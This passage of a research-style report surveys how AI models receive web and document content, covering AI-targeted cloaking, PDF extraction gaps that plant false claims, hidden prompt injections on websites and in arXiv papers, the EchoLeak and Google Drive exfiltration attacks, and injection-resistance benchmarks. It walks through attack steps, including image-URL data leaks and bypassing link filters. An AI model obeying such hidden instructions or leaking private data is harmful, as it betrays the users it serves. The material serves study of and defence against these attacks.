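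Proposals submitted to the IETF, the organisation that publishes the HTTP standard, could make such checks easier. One would have servers list the versions they hold. Another would add ways to find corresponding versions for people and machines and to verify that they are consistent. These are drafts and have no official force.

### What Content-Signal commits a publisher to

Cloudflare's converted pages also carry different permissions from the originals. Cloudflare (2025) introduced Content Signals, which let publishers state how others may use their material. The three signals are `search`, for ordinary search results; `ai-input`, for giving the content to a model that is answering a question; and `ai-train`, for training. "Yes" means that a company may collect the content for that use, and "no" means that it may not. Leaving a signal out neither grants nor restricts permission.

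Signals do not block anyone from copying a page, but a "no" is meant to have legal effect. The policy defines it as an express reservation of rights under Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, which allows automated copying for data analysis unless the rights holder has reserved those rights.

If the site's own server sends no Content-Signal header, Cloudflare adds one to the Markdown version with "yes" for all three uses. Cloudflare reasons that a publisher who offers Markdown wants AI systems to use it. That may be true of answering questions, but it doesn't follow that the publisher agrees to training. A software company might want coding agents to read its manual without wanting the text used to train models.

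Cloudflare was more cautious in 2025, when it added signals to the robots.txt files it manages for more than 3.8 million domains. It set search to "yes" and training to "no", but left out `ai-input` because it did not want to guess its customers' preferences.

A site that uses both features could therefore refuse training in robots.txt and permit it in the header of every Markdown page. A company accused of ignoring the refusal could point to the permission. The policy's wording doesn't settle whether a default the publisher never chose legally counts as consent. The documentation mentions only one way to override the default, which is for the site's own server to send the header.

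IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal*, a survey by the news industry's technical standards body, found Content Signals in the robots.txt files of 21 out of 502 news publishers, and all 21 had "no" for training. Seventeen of them had the same combination of signals as Cloudflare's managed file, so they may also have accepted a default. But Cloudflare presents the managed file to customers as a way to refuse AI training, while it presents the Markdown feature as a format conversion.

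### Whether a machine version is worthwhile

The main argument for a machine version is lower cost, but many tools would save less than the published figures suggest. Checkly's own documentation page took 180,573 tokens as HTML and 478 as Markdown. But few models would receive all that HTML. According to Checkly, Claude Code converts a fetched page to Markdown itself, then has a smaller model summarise it. Sending Markdown to a tool like that saves download time and processing, but its main model would never have read the full HTML.

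There is little evidence that Markdown improves accuracy. *MemoPhishAgent* (2026) tested a system on one task, identifying fraudulent websites, and found nearly the same performance with Markdown as with HTML, though Markdown was cheaper. Plain text did a few points worse, perhaps because it lacks headings and links.

Publishers may also want control over the conversion. AI companies already turn pages into Markdown by their own methods, and Cloudflare argues that the result may not be what the author intended. That is a good reason for publishers to write or check their own Markdown, but a weaker one for accepting an automatic conversion they never look at.

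Search companies have mostly been sceptical. Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare’s Markdown for Agents AI feature has SEOs on alert* quotes John Mueller of Google, who asked why a language model would want "a page that no user sees" when it can read HTML. Fabrice Canel of Microsoft said that versions no user sees are often neglected or broken, and that Microsoft would crawl the normal page anyway to compare the two. Jono Alderson, a consultant, said that once a machine version exists, every outside system has to decide which version to trust. If AI companies fetch both versions to compare them, much of the saving disappears.

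In a guide announced on 15 May, Google (2026) tells site owners they don't need llms.txt or Markdown files to appear in Search or its AI features, because "Google Search itself doesn't use them". Google later clarified that such files neither help nor harm a site's ranking and that keeping them for other services is fine, Search Engine Journal reported.

Other parts of Google take a different approach. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s llms.txt Guidance Depends On Which Product You Ask* reports that Lighthouse, Google's tool for testing websites, now includes an experimental check for llms.txt when assessing a site's readiness for AI agents. Google's developer documentation also offers Markdown files. Mueller, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google adds markdown files to help docs*, said the files were not for search but could make sense for developers who want to reuse a page. These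 positions are compatible because a search engine can already process HTML, while a coding agent may be looking up a single command in a manual.

There is little evidence on whether offering Markdown gets publishers mentioned in AI answers. Mohanadasan's log could not show whether any of the 1,421 requests led to a citation or a visit. Mohanadasan suggests testing this directly on a site that offers Markdown for some pages but not others, and comparing how often AI systems cite each group over at least 60 days. The test would need a site that receives far more than 32 such requests a day.

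## Servers that detect AI readers and send them different content

Even if a visitor never asks for a particular format, a server can tell whether it is software or a person from the name it gives, the network its request comes from, and how its browser is set up and behaves. The server can then send an AI reader a different format, a shorter page, an error, a demand for payment or false information, while people who open the same address get the ordinary page.

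### How a server recognises an AI reader

The simplest way for a server to detect an AI reader is to check the user agent, the name a program gives when it requests a page. When someone asks ChatGPT about a page, OpenAI's servers may fetch it under the name ChatGPT-User, while OpenAI's GPTBot collects training data. A server can detect such names with a single rule, but programs don't have to give a name, and any program can give a false one.

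In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), Seiden, Kim and colleagues worked out which website visitors supply which chatbots. They ran 20 websites that gave each visitor different invented facts, such as a person's home town. Two months later they asked 22 chatbots about the sites, and 18 repeated some of the facts. Six of those repeated facts that the sites had given only to visitors identifying themselves as ordinary browsers. Ten repeated facts given to the crawlers of the search engines Google, Bing or Brave. A server that looked only for the names of AI companies' crawlers would have missed these visits.

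Servers can detect AI readers by network address, which is harder to fake than the name a program sends with its request. Many AI services connect from data centres, and some companies publish the addresses they use. But this method can miss agents that run on the user's own computer or route their requests through home internet connections.

The encrypted connection can also help a server identify the program visiting it. A browser opens the connection with a message listing the encryption methods it supports, and this list varies between programs. Once the page has loaded, its scripts can also read details such as screen size, installed fonts and number of processor cores.

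In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) measured how much each clue reveals about a visitor. They recorded visits to test sites by six AI agents, three older browser-automation programs and people. They then trained a classifier on 80 per cent of the visits to identify the visitor, and tested it on the rest.

| Clue | When the server has it | Visits identified correctly |
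|---|---|---|
| Network address | At first contact | 59.6% |
| Opening encryption message | At first contact | 45.4% |
| Both of these | At first contact | 80.6% |
| HTTP headers and browser details | Partly with the request, mostly after scripts run | 93.1% |
| All of these | After scripts run | 99.3% |

The low figures understate how well a server can detect AI readers, because the classifier had to name the exact tool rather than just separate AI from people. It identified OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent every time from the encryption message alone. The high figures may be too optimistic, because all the human visits came from two Linux laptops and real visitors vary far more. "Stealth" modes often made agents easier to detect, because they produced combinations of details that ordinary browsers do not have.

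Fayolle and colleagues left out the ordinary chat versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity because they were trivial to detect. These assistants usually fetch a page with a simple request and don't run its scripts.

Servers can also identify agents by their behaviour. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with 56 students who booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test site. The agents' pointers jumped straight to each target instead of moving across the screen as the students' did. Some agents pasted text into forms, while others typed with only a few milliseconds between keys. A classifier that used only behaviour scored 0.999 out of 1 on these tasks, but between 0.63 and 0.80 on a task that was not in its training data. A server can observe behaviour only after it has sent the first page, so it can change only later pages in response.

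The ordinary tools available to site owners work less well than these researchers' methods. When Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, six of the seven agents still completed the tasks. The controls fully blocked only Manus, which probably identifies itself.

Agents can also prove who they are with Web Bot Auth, a system in which they add a cryptographic signature to their requests. The signature is much harder to forge than a user-agent string. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, but several other agents do not. Publishers can use a reliable signature to decide which agents to admit or charge, but a dishonest site can also use it to decide which agents to mislead. This makes agents that identify themselves honestly the easiest to target.

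### Tests of AI-targeted cloaking

SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) reports two tests from October of that year. In the first, SPLX made a website for an invented designer named Zerphina Quortane. People saw an ordinary portfolio. When a request's user agent belonged to an AI tool, the server instead sent a profile describing Quortane as a saboteur with failed projects and ethical violations. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in assistant, repeated the accusations, as did other AI tools. Neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity detected a problem.

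The second test used CVs from five invented job applicants, each on its own web page. Four pages were the same for everyone. The fifth sent AI tools a version with grander job titles and extra claims of leadership. Atlas gave that applicant 88 points out of 100 and ranked her first. When SPLX gave the same model local copies of the CVs that people saw, she scored 26 and came last. The other four scores did not change.

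The better CV unsurprisingly got a better score, and the applicant could have told the same lies on the visible page. Cloaking made the lies harder to catch, because a recruiter who checked the page would have seen only the modest version.

These tests show that the method can work, but not how reliably. SPLX, which sells AI security services, built all the pages itself and does not report how many times it ran each test. No other website mentioned the designer, so the assistants had nothing to compare the profile with.

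It is also unclear how the server recognised Atlas. SPLX says the server checked the user agent, but Wang and colleagues note that browsing agents often have the same user agent as an ordinary browser. Perhaps the assistant in Atlas fetched the pages through OpenAI's servers, with a user agent that identified it. In that case the tests are little evidence of what happens when Atlas opens a page in the browser itself.

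*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes a more dangerous use of cloaking, a "parallel-poisoned web" that only AI agents receive. The server sends a page with malicious instructions to visitors it identifies with high confidence as AI agents, and a harmless page to everyone else, including people, known security crawlers and visitors it can't identify.

Zychlinski, who works at the software company JFrog, tried this on an internal website with documentation for programmers. People saw the documentation, while agents saw a page with a demand for a secret key stored on the user's computer. The attack succeeded against the coding tool Cursor with each of three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The test was small, covering one page and one tool with models from 2025, but it shows that an attacker who uses cloaking does not need white text or tiny letters. The demand could be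 in plain view because no person would receive that page, and a filter for hidden text would find nothing.

The study by Seiden and colleagues is broader evidence that chatbots repeat whatever a server sends them. But its prompts made this more likely by asking the chatbots to report the sites' claims about themselves even if no other source confirmed them.

### Search engines' rules against cloaking

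Search engines have dealt with cloaking for decades. Google defines it as showing different content to users and search engines in order to manipulate rankings and mislead users. One of its examples is a site that shows search engines a page about travel and shows people a page about discount drugs. Another is a server that inserts text into a page only when the user agent belongs to a search engine. Sites that use cloaking may rank lower or disappear from the results.

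The policy allows servers to detect crawlers. A newspaper may show Google an article that other visitors must pay for, as long as Google sees what a subscriber would see. Google's *Dynamic rendering as a workaround* also allows a site that builds its pages with scripts to detect crawlers that can't run them and send those crawlers a finished page, provided the content is similar. Sending crawlers a page about dogs when people get one about cats would be cloaking. Google no longer recommends dynamic rendering, but only because it adds complexity.

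On 15 May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies also cover AI-generated answers in Google Search. The clarification added no new rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The policies do not apply to other companies' assistants.

To enforce such a rule, a search engine has to see the page as other visitors do. For *Cloak of Visibility*, a study at Google, Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues obtained ten cloaking programs from underground markets, priced from $167 to $13,188. Three of the programs used a list of more than 54,000 network addresses belonging to search engines and other crawlers, and the list's seller updated it twice a day. Even if Google's crawler had been disguised as an ordinary browser, these programs would still have identified it by its address.

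The researchers instead fetched every page with 11 browser profiles. Some imitated Google's crawler and others imitated desktop or mobile browsers, and they connected through Google's network, data centres, homes and mobile phone companies. Each profile fetched each page three times to measure how much the page changed for innocent reasons, such as breaking news. A classifier then compared the text, images, structure and redirects that the profiles received.

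The classifier was right about 95.5 per cent of 94,946 labelled pages. It wrongly flagged 0.9 per cent of the honest pages and missed 18 per cent of the pages labelled as cloaked, although some of the missed pages had gone offline or had never cloaked. The overall accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because 79 per cent of the pages were honest, so a program that flagged nothing would have been right 79 per cent of the time.

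The researchers then applied the classifier to Google results for search terms that attract fraud. They found cloaking in 11.7 per cent of the results for luxury goods and 4.9 per cent of the advertisements for health products and software. These rates do not apply to the web as a whole.

### Why an ordinary crawl cannot measure the practice

A web archive such as Common Crawl contains only what servers sent to its own crawler. The studies of hidden web text that are based on searches of these archives therefore miss pages that servers send only to ChatGPT.

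Researchers could catch the simplest cases, such as SPLX's test sites, by fetching each page a second time under an AI tool's name. But an outside researcher can copy only the name, not OpenAI's network addresses, so a server that checks both would send the ordinary page. Google let Invernizzi and colleagues make requests from inside its network, and a similar study of AI readers would need AI companies to cooperate.

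Seiden and colleagues could tell from chatbots' answers what content the chatbots had received, but only because the researchers ran the websites and knew which facts they had given each visitor. If a chatbot gives a wrong price from someone else's site, the cause could be cloaking, an old copy of the page or a mistake by the model.

Even a good detector would produce many false alarms if cloaking is rare. Suppose that one page in 1,000 is cloaked, and that a detector with the error rates from the Google study examines a million pages. It would find 820 of the 1,000 cloaked pages and wrongly flag about 9,000 legitimate ones, so 11 of every 12 alarms would be false. Legitimate differences between what sites send to people and to machines have also become more common since that study, because many sites now send AI tools Markdown or an error page.

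Zychlinski's paper lists large-scale detection of AI-targeted cloaking as future work. The evidence so far comes from sites that researchers built, so it is unknown how often real sites do this.

### Where negotiation becomes cloaking

Whether a server is negotiating content or cloaking depends on what it sends, not on how it recognised the reader. A shop that detects AI tools and sends them a separate version of its price list could be doing either.

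A server that detects an AI reader and sends it the same text in another format is still doing ordinary content negotiation. Butcher (2026) recommends such a system in *Your Website Now Has Two Audiences*, written for Akamai, a company that delivers web pages for other businesses. Akamai's software classifies each visitor, then sends AI tools the same product data without the menus and scripts. Conductor's *What Is AEO Cloaking?* counts even a different HTML structure for bots as cloaking. Google's exception for similar content contradicts that view, and Conductor sells a competing approach, but Conductor is right to warn that separate versions can come to differ over time.

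Under Liu and Ming's test, a shop that sends AI readers a shortened page can leave out the menu but not the note that prices exclude tax. If the shop does cut something important, it would help to state that some content has been removed, so that the assistant could warn the user.

A shop's server might send AI agents a version of its page that adds a claim to be the best-value supplier in the region. The claim might be true, but customers and competitors can't challenge it because they never see it. An assistant may also present it to the user as its own finding. This is cloaking, and it matches Google's example of text inserted only for search engines. It is harder to judge a shop that sends only agents useful facts, such as the number of items in stock, but the shop could resolve this by putting those facts on the visible page too.

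Showing people a price of €1,200 and AI tools a false price of €12,000 is cloaking by any definition. The only defence for serving false facts would be that nobody could rely on them. That was true of Seiden and colleagues' sites, which described people and companies that did not exist.

### Publishers' reasons for withholding content

Some publishers see cloaking as self-defence. In *Quick Tip*, a May article for the marketing agency iPullRank, King (2026) argues that companies should keep their original research from AI crawlers. A survey may take months, but a competitor can ask a chatbot to extract the results and write a new article from them. King suggests loading the valuable parts of a page with a script that the server refuses to send to AI crawlers. People would still see everything, as would Google and Bing, whose crawlers run scripts. King notes that ChatGPT, unlike Google, has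 no published rule against this.

King acknowledges that a determined competitor can get around the method by using an ordinary browser's name, and says that it stops "the lazy 95%" of automated copying, but gives no evidence for the figure. A larger problem is that the method still gives search engines full access. Seiden and colleagues found that many chatbots use content from search engines' crawlers, so the protected research could still reach the chatbots.

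Publishers can also refuse AI crawlers openly. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6 per cent of the million most popular websites, and 25.2 per cent of the top thousand, barred GPTBot in their robots.txt files. Some news organisations bar the popular AI crawlers except for one whose owner has paid for a licence. Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl service lets sites charge for each visit instead. Licensing and charging both require publishers to detect AI agents reliably, which they could no longer do if all agents disguised themselves as people to avoid cloaking.

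Decoy pages are a more aggressive response. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth leads suspected bots to AI-generated pages designed to waste their time and computing power. Fayolle and colleagues expect such traps to become more common, along with cryptographic identification. A publisher whose refusals a crawler has ignored has some justification for using them. (The section on traps for AI readers covers hidden instructions with the same purpose.)

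When a publisher in a dispute with an AI company sends the company's assistant altered content, the person who asked the question gets the wrong answer. The harm depends largely on whether the assistant can tell that something is missing. If the server refuses the request, the assistant can report that it could not read the page, and the user can visit the site. But a page with an unmarked gap looks complete, and a decoy or a false price may look genuine. A user who opens the link to check will see the normal page and may blame the assistant for the error. Publishers can protect their work without deceiving users by refusing access, charging for it or marking what they have left out.

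Chatbots can also keep repeating false content after a site stops serving it. Seiden and colleagues took half of their sites offline and barred all bots from the other half. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots continued to return content from both groups. If a shop sent AI tools a false price and then corrected it, assistants could still quote the false one.

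## What models do with text their users cannot see

Hidden text cannot affect a model's answer if the ingestion pipeline removes it first. A model that receives the text may repeat a false claim, such as the €12,000 total on the clerk's invoice, or obey a hidden instruction, such as the one to approve the invoice. Models seem to repeat false claims nearly every time they receive them, but they seldom obey the instructions that people have so far hidden on websites.

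### False claims in seven commercial services

In March 2026 Liu and Ming tested whether their 25 extraction gaps could change the answers of commercial AI services. They sent PDFs through the developer interfaces of seven models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3, Grok 4.2, Kimi K2.6, Qwen-Long and GLM-5.1.

The test documents were one page long and covered two tasks. In one, the model summarised a document whose extracted text contained a false claim that was not on the page. In the other, it answered a short question, for example about a review code that was LARK-27 on the page but LARK-27XQ9 in the extracted text. Eleven gaps suited both tasks and the rest suited only one, which made 36 combinations of gap and task. Liu and Ming tried each combination ten times on every service. They read every summary that appeared to contain the false claim, and did not count those in which the model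 only warned about hidden text.

The 1,260 control runs used the same visible text and question, with the gap removed from each document. None produced a planted claim or answer, so the models were not inventing them.

All seven services were vulnerable. Gemini 3 had the fewest successful gaps, with 12 of 25, and GPT-5.4 had the most, with 21. Liu and Ming counted a gap as successful if it worked in at least one of the ten calls. This is a lenient threshold, but a stricter one would have changed little. Of the 252 combinations of gap, task and service, 169 worked at least once, and 161 of those worked at least eight times out of ten.

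Ten calls are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Eight successes out of ten, for instance, are consistent with a true rate from 49 to 94 per cent. But the results were nearly all or nothing, which suggests that the outcome depended on whether the false text reached the model. Liu and Ming could not look inside the services, so they could not confirm this for the 83 combinations that never worked.

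OpenAI and Anthropic normally supply page images along with the extracted text, so some of the models probably had the information needed to detect the discrepancy. If images were supplied during the test, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 received a picture of the correct page and still gave answers found only in the text. Adding page images is therefore not enough to protect the user, because the model also has to check them against the text.

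### Why the pipeline matters more than the model

Liu and Ming found no sign that Anthropic's more capable models notice more of these discrepancies. Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, failed on the same 15 gaps as Sonnet 4.6 and the much stronger Opus 4.7.

OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 failed on the same 21 gaps, while GPT-5.5 failed on 18. The three that no longer worked were text beyond the edge of the page, text with a font size near zero and text with zero height. OpenAI may have changed how it processes PDFs for GPT-5.5, though a smarter model could also explain the improvement. GPT-5.4 also resisted these three gaps, and one of the reading-order gaps, when Liu and Ming used it through Microsoft's cloud service Azure instead of OpenAI's own interface. The model was nominally the same, so Azure probably processed the PDF differently. Sonnet 4.6 failed on 15 gaps both on Amazon's Bedrock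 and through Anthropic.

The companies' chat websites gave different results again.

| Model | Gaps that worked through the developer interface, of 25 | Gaps that worked through web chat, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen (Qwen-Long, and Qwen 3.5 in web chat) | 17 | 13 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |

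Gemini's zero applies only to short files, because its web version behaved differently with 120 pages. The other differences go in both directions, so a company that tests a model through one route can't assume the result holds for another.

Each service also had its own pattern of failures. Gemini 3's developer interface let through ten of the eleven kinds of invisible text but none of the font-decoding gaps. Qwen-Long got the word order wrong in all three reading-order tests. Kimi mostly dropped hidden paragraphs that stood alone, but it often kept a few invisible characters added to a visible line. A filter that works on whole blocks of text would behave like this. It would remove a hidden paragraph about a company's finances but leave the extra characters in LARK-27XQ9.

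Running a model on one's own computer does not avoid the problem. Liu and Ming tested two popular programs for doing this, Ollama and LM Studio, and inspected the input each passed to its model. The false text reached the model for 16 gaps with Ollama and 17 with LM Studio. Both programs ignored ActualText, as the six text converters had. In three other cases, LM Studio stalled on the garbled output of an incomplete font.

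The model can still matter. An agent that can choose how to read a file, like the more successful coding agents in Li's tests, has some chance of finding a discrepancy, whereas a model that receives only LARK-27XQ9 has nothing to compare it with.

### Instructions taken from real websites

Liu and Ming planted only claims. Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models obey instructions, using text from their web census. They chose 100 different instructions at random, each with a page it came from, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats (plain text, HTML source, full response and snapshot), for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers read every answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead of summarising the page.

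The models obeyed the hidden instructions in 81 trials, or about 1.6 per cent. The three smallest models, with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), obeyed in 4.2 per cent of their trials. The rate was 0.6 per cent for the medium-sized models, 1.2 per cent for the large ones, and 0.6 per cent for the two models whose size is secret, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini. The smallest models therefore obeyed most often, but above that size the rate did not consistently fall as models got larger. The large group includes Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, so age may be part of the reason.

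The form of the page made a larger difference. The last column of the table is calculated from the previous two and excludes trials in which the model gave no usable answer.

| Form of the page | Model obeyed | No usable answer | Obeyed, as a share of usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML source | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Full response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

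Small models were again the weakest, following the instructions in 8.0 per cent of the plain-text trials. The other groups followed them in 2.4 to 3.4 per cent.

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to clues missing from plain text. A style rule or a header name can help a model identify text that is not part of the article. Without them, the instruction looks like any other paragraph on the page.

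HTML source and full responses are also much longer, and some exceeded the models' context windows, so the models gave no answer. These failures count as not obeying, which makes the rates for both forms too low. The last column of the table corrects for this and the rates change little, so the failures explain only a small part of the gap. Even if the models had obeyed in 3.9 per cent of the failed HTML trials, the overall HTML rate would have been about 1.9 per cent, half the rate for plain text.

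Length might still matter in the trials that produced answers, because a sentence may have less influence among thousands of tokens of code. The experiment did not separate the effect of length from that of the clues. Snapshots offer a partial check, because they caused few failures and still had a low rate. But a snapshot leaves out some hidden text, so in some of those trials the model probably never received the instruction.

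The plain-text rate of 3.9 per cent has the same problem and may understate how often the model obeys. If any of the 100 instructions were in headers or comments, a model given plain text never received them, yet those trials count as ones in which it did not obey. The rate among the instructions it did receive would then be higher than 3.9 per cent.

The researchers also recorded when a model pointed out the injection. GPT-5.4 and Seed 2.0 mini did so in 25.1 per cent of trials, and the small models in 4.8 per cent. In six trials, a model identified the instruction and followed it anyway, for example by warning the user about the page and then switching to German as instructed.

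For someone who summarises ordinary web pages, the risk is small. With such instructions on about 8 pages in a million, a model that obeyed at the plain-text rate would do so on roughly one page in three million. This is a rough figure, because the trials gave every distinct instruction equal weight and some occur on far more pages than others. It also says little about a recruiter who receives applications from people with a reason to hide instructions. (The next section covers hidden instructions in CVs and research papers.)

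### Why claims succeed where commands fail

A model that repeats a hidden claim in a summary is doing what the user asked, which was to report what the document contains. Developers can't train it to distrust everything in a document without making it useless. But a hidden command conflicts with the user's request, and many of the commands on websites begin with a stock phrase. Developers can train models to resist commands with either feature.

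The comparison is not entirely fair, though. Liu and Ming designed short documents in which the false text was plausible and relevant to the question. Khodayari and colleagues used whatever instructions they found on websites, including requests for random numbers and a demand that the model delete its training data. Few site owners could have tested their wording on 13 models first.

Models followed hidden instructions much more often when the instructions fitted the task, as in Xiong and colleagues' tests with company slogans and Aiersilan and colleagues' tests with school assignments. An instruction to mention a product favourably is close to a claim that the product is good, and a model has less reason to reject it than an order to abandon the user's request.

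The two kinds of failure also differ in how easily a user can notice them. A list of random numbers in place of a summary is obviously wrong, but a user who asks for the total of an invoice and gets €12,000 would have to check the page to discover the error.

### How tool access turns a bad summary into a data leak

A model that only writes answers can mislead its user, but an agent that can also search private files may give their contents to someone else. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files and chats. The company named the flaw EchoLeak, and public records list it as CVE-2025-32711. An attack would have worked as follows:

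1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. The wording seems to address the employee, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection does not recognise it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot's search finds the email relevant and places it in the model's context, along with internal company documents.
3. The model follows the instructions and writes the web address of an image, adding confidential information from its context to the end of the address.
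4. The employee's software requests the image in order to display it. The request carries the full address, including the confidential information, to the attacker's server.

The text did not have to be invisible, because the employee never had to open the email. The employee did not have to click on anything either. Copilot was designed to block the last two steps by removing links to outside sites and limiting where images could come from. The researchers got round these protections by writing links in a form Copilot did not recognise and by using a Microsoft service that was on the permitted list and could pass the request on.

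Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers were affected. The title of a 2025 paper by Reddy and Gujral calls the case the first real-world attack of its kind on a working language-model product.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of the company Zenity demonstrated a similar attack on ChatGPT, using a document instead of an email. ChatGPT can connect to a user's Google Drive, and anyone who knows the user's email address can share a file with that account. The researchers shared a document that appeared to be meeting notes but also contained a long instruction in tiny white letters.

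When the user asked ChatGPT to summarise the meeting, the hidden text described the request as a mistake and instructed the model to search the Drive for API keys (passwords that programs use to connect to online services) and put them in the address of an image. ChatGPT checked image addresses before loading them, but the researchers used an address on Microsoft's cloud storage, which passed the check. They reported the problem to OpenAI, which added a countermeasure. The method could extract short items such as keys but not whole documents.

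In both cases the model made the same mistake as one that prints random numbers instead of a summary. The damage was greater because the assistant had access to private files and the user's software would send a request to an outside server without the user's approval. If the user had uploaded Bargury's document to an assistant with no connection to Google Drive, the worst result would have been a missing summary. Both attacks sent data out through the display of images, which few users would think of as a way to send it.

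These cases show that such leaks were possible in widely used products, but not how often attempts would have succeeded. The researchers had time to refine their wording and look for gaps in the products' protections. Both companies have closed the routes the researchers used.

### Current models under deliberate attack

AI companies publish system cards about the abilities and risks of new models, and these now include how well the models resist injections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, includes results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan also ran a large public competition in attacking AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe it in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes.

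The benchmark measures how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. Most of the figures below come from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and the one for Opus 4.8 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Company | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
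| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Attackers succeed much more often when they can make repeated attempts. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20 per cent of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would be about 38 per cent. The difference suggests that Sol resists some attacks almost every time and is much weaker against others. Someone who can send an assistant hundreds of emails can search for the attacks that work.

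The success of an attack also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported results from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. All 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

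Anthropic's newer models are considerably better at resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. This is a strong result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, it would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 2 per cent. A review of the September system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports a further improvement in resistance to indirect prompt injection.

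OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find successful attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results from a 3 August update. When GPT-Red attacked Sol directly, as a user would, it succeeded about 0.05 per cent of the time. Instructions hidden in material the model read through a tool, such as emails, web pages and uploaded files, succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time, about 75 times as often.

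In the same tests, the rate for indirect attacks was 3.32 per cent for Terra and 2.94 per cent for Luna. Luna was the most resistant of the three models in OpenAI's tests and the least resistant in Gray Swan's. Both results could be right, because the two sets of attacks were different, but a company choosing between these models could reach opposite conclusions depending on which figures it used.

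Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes its method of using automated attackers that revise their wording in response to the model's behaviour. Some defences that stopped fixed attacks worked much less well once the attackers could adapt.

That finding also explains why the laboratories' figures are not comparable with the 5,200 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1 per cent for a single attempt is close to the 3.9 per cent for plain text, but the attacks on Sol were designed to succeed, while the web instructions were mostly crude and unchanging. The laboratories also mostly test agents with tools, which an attacker tries to turn against the user, while Khodayari and colleagues tested only summaries and counted any obedience, however harmless. A current model would probably do better on their 100 web pages than most of the 13 models they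 tested.

Schneier says of the Opus 5 results that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. These tests measure how well models resist commands, so they provide no evidence on how current models handle false claims.

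## Hidden instructions in papers, CVs and court filings

Researchers, job applicants and litigants all submit documents for someone else to judge. If that person uses a language model to read the document, the writer can gain by hiding a sentence that only the model reads. The person sees an ordinary page and has no particular reason to distrust the model's assessment. Rivals and opponents can't see the sentence either, so they can't object to it.

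These authors also know more than most website owners about what the model will be asked to do. A reviewer will ask it for strengths, weaknesses and a score, and an employer will ask it to rank candidates. An author can word the hidden text to fit that task, and such instructions succeeded more often than unrelated ones in the experiments described earlier.

### The arXiv papers

Journals and academic conferences ask other researchers, usually anonymous, to recommend whether to accept each submission. In July 2025 the news magazine Nikkei Asia reported that 17 papers on arXiv, where researchers post work before formal publication, contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, quotes the main findings. The lead authors came from 14 institutions, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University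 and Columbia University, and most of the papers were in computer science. The instructions were one to three sentences long, in white or tiny letters, and included phrases such as "give a positive review only". According to Search Engine Journal, the institutions were in eight countries.

In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) searched arXiv for similar phrases on 7 July and found 18 papers, which fall into four types.

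| What the hidden text asked for | Papers |
|---|---|
| A positive review, sometimes with no negative points | 10 |
| A recommendation to accept the paper | 3 |
| Both of these | 2 |
| A review that follows a detailed outline | 3 |

The outline listed four strengths for the model to praise. It limited the weaknesses to trivial ones, such as the formatting of figures.

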